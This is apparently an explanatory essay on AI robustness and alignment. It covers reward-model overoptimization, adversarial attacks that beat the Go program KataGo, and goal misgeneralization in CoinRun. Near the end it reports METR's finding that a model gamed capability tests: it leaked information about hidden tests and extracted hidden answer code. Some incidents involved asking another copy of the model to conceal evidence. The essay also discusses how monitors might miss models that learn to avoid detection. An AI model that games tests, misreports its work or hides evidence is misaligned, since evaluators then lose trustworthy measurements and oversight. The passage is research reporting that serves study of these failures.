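This example uses invented values: α = 1, β = 0.3, and a proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*. With 40 answers, KL is 3.69 − 0.975 = 2.71 and *d* is 1.65, so the gold reward is 1.65 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.65) = 0.83.

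| Answers to choose from | KL | *d* | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 2.71 | 1.65 | 1.98 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), or about 43 answers. After that, the proxy's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

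One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, a tornado from 100 and a pothole from 30,000. The proxy scored the tornado far higher than the sponge, while the gold model scored it far lower. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which shows that it too is a learned model that makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

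#### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If quality *X* and error *Z* are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score *s* is

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The other half is luck, but the true score still rises.

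For quality to fall as the reward model's score rises, the relation between the two has to change, and Gao's group thinks that distribution shift is mainly responsible. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. As optimisation makes the answers longer, they move outside the range it learned from, and eventually extra length no longer improves them. The group had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The training process itself produces these unfamiliar inputs, whereas a car's classifier encounters them on the road.

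Some of the results suggest that the problem need not get worse as systems become more capable. It was smaller with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. But none of these models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the group warns that its curves may not hold for models that are.

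Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. That test used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward.

More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as

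√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. If *K* is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent random draw, which is a large simplification. It still fitted their experiments closely, in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for proxies of up to 4 billion.

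### A superhuman Go program loses to a weak opponent

One reply to FAR.AI's argument is that the helpers will become robust as they become more capable. Go is a good test of this, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it could not read the network's weights.

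The adversarial program won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

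More search time made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. Its win rate fell from 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps before each move to 72% at 10 million steps, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the patched program with a slight variation on the same trick.

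In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' patch, after much more training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program learned to resist it. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

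| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' patch, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' patch, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

(The rows involve different attackers, so they don't rank the defences.) All but one of these attacks used some version of the ring. The exception tricked KataGo into giving away two stones that it could not safely win back. Human players find the versions of the ring similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

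These results refute the claim that robustness comes automatically with capability, but not the weaker claim that capability and deliberate effort together make attacks harder. Search and training both hindered the attackers, and one attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The attackers could also practise as often as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats, which a human opponent would not allow. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and some evidence from language models is more encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), training a model against an automated attacker fairly steadily improved its resistance to attacks kept out of training.

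KataGo was trained to win and the adversary stopped it from winning, so its losses are not examples of misalignment. They are relevant to alignment because KataGo evaluates positions with a learned model, much as a reward model evaluates outputs. That model was superhuman on ordinary positions but confidently wrong on a few strange ones, which an opponent that any decent amateur could beat had found by practising against KataGo. A language model may therefore be able to exploit its reward model without being more capable than it, if training gives it enough attempts.

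### Incompetence or the wrong aim

In 2023 FAR.AI's researchers guessed that there was a 20% chance that someone would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. They counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. In the same article, they conceded that incompetence is one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable, and they thought it plausible that many of the weaknesses would disappear in truly intelligent systems.

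The case against learning about alignment from classifiers is that their errors reflect limited ability rather than wrong goals. A car that misses a trailer has failed to do what its designers wanted, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing another goal. A better detector would find the trailer, and larger models trained on more pictures do handle unfamiliar scenes better. A misaligned system may perceive its surroundings accurately and use that knowledge for the wrong purpose, so making it more capable would make it more dangerous. A research agenda summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists robustness and alignment as separate problems.

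*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difference in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

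They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that ran into an enemy or got stuck would instead have shown a failure of capability. Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward is low in the new situation and that

P(behaviour | some goal) > P(behaviour | no goal)

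on average. The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would act as this one did, and the right side is the probability that a program with no goal would do so. A car that drives under a trailer because its detector reported nothing gives no evidence of a new goal. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is much easier to explain if its goal was to go right.

Langosco's group argues that the second kind of failure may be worse, because an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one causes only accidents. Accidents can also kill, but the argument is about how the danger grows as systems become more capable. The CoinRun experiment cannot test this, because its agent could not do any harm.

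#### What CoinRun shares with a missed trailer

The CoinRun agent failed because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, just as an image classifier can score equally well on a set of farm photographs by detecting grass or cows. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares goal misgeneralisation to shortcut learning in which the shortcut is a goal instead of a rule for acting.

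The familiar remedy of more varied training data helps here too. When Langosco's group placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. A developer who knows which two things to separate can do so easily, but, as with overturned lorries, it is hard to think of them in advance.

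It is also not entirely clear that the agent had the wrong goal. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained with the coin in one place might fail to recognise it elsewhere, which would be a failure of perception. They also found that the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The coin may have attracted it a little, although *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain such a small advantage.

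*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. It studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Making that estimate is a matter of capability, but an agent that does it better also rejects more of the targets it should not pursue, so one improvement can reduce both kinds of failure.

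The strongest link between classifiers and alignment is that a classifier's mistake can cause misalignment in a system trained on its scores. A reward model that overrates long answers has made an ordinary classifier's mistake, but the language model trained on its scores may become very good at pursuing the wrong aim, writing long answers. This answers the objection that classifier failures have nothing to do with alignment, but only for training that relies on a learned grader. In CoinRun, the reward was correct every time and the agent still learned to run past the coin, so a perfect reward model would not have prevented that failure.

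### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work supports the view that ordinary progress will solve goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that it helps to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the right has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the method trains the agent on the levels that expose its mistake. The method still needs a source of levels that includes some of these, and a reward that is correct for them. The agent in *CoinRun* kept learning without further reward in levels with the coin in new places, and reportedly pursued the coin correctly. These results are encouraging, but they come from simple games where the intended goal is obvious.

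#### Are failures consistent?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of failure by checking whether a model makes the same mistake each time. It uses a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16 and its mean squared error is the same. *The Hot Mess of AI* treats the first pattern as systematic misalignment and compares the second to an industrial accident. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

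If that pattern holds in real systems, the failures of very capable models may look more like road crashes than the pursuit of a hidden goal. But consistency is a poor test of whether a system has the wrong aim. A detector that misses every trailer seen from the side makes the same mistake each time, so its error would count as bias under the formula, even though the detector is just bad at recognising trailers.

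#### Cheating on a test of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear reward hacking when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

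The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI also acknowledges in the model's documentation that the model sometimes cheated (reported in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

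Cheating of this kind supports part of the alignment argument, since a capable system got a high score in a way that its evaluators did not want. But it doesn't show that brittle classifiers cause such behaviour. In the two examples, the model found information that the evaluators had failed to hide, and its cheating did not depend on a learned model mistaking a bad answer for a good one. Better security would have kept that information hidden, whereas a more robust classifier would not have. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might have helped. The tests also cannot show what the model learned to pursue in training.

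METR drew some reassurance from the result. The model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents and reported them to METR. This suggests that the company would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. The inference is weak in one respect, because the number of incidents that monitors catch does not reveal how many they miss. METR recognises this and says that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the reported incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A long run without visible incidents could also make human monitors less attentive, as automation complacency did in cars. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

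A model that learns to exploit its graders might also behave worse in other settings, so a small flaw in one grader could have wide effects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on misalignment that emerges from such reward hacking. This effect would considerably strengthen FAR.AI's case, but it would apply to every kind of grader, including ordinary test programs with no classifier.

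### What the study of failures has contributed

The most practical contribution so far has been a better way to find faults. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang's group knows, nobody exploited its blind spot until a program trained to beat it did. Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence must be tested against new attacks designed to defeat it. KataGo's patch would have looked like a complete success if Tseng's group had tested it only against the old adversary.

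Work on reward models has also given developers some rules for training, such as limiting how far a language model can move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues describe this as the consensus recipe and add that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In Gao's experiments, penalizing movement worked no better than stopping training early, although the group warned that this might depend on the settings it used.

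Another rule is to collect fresh human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them, so that the language model's latest answers are no longer unfamiliar to it. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer divides the same amount of optimisation into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by

β*d* ln *k*

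Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4β*d*. The group did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. FAR.AI's researchers also warn that a system may find new mistakes faster than people can correct them.

FAR.AI would rather design alignment methods that still work when the helper is exploitable. The police and driving cases give this approach some practical support, because independent evidence against a suspect, or a map that keeps Autopilot off unsuitable roads, does not share the classifier's weakness. An equivalent is harder to find for a language model whose work people can't easily check, because the second check may be another learned model with similar weaknesses.

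Tseng's group still thinks that training against enough different attacks might produce a fully robust Go program. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.
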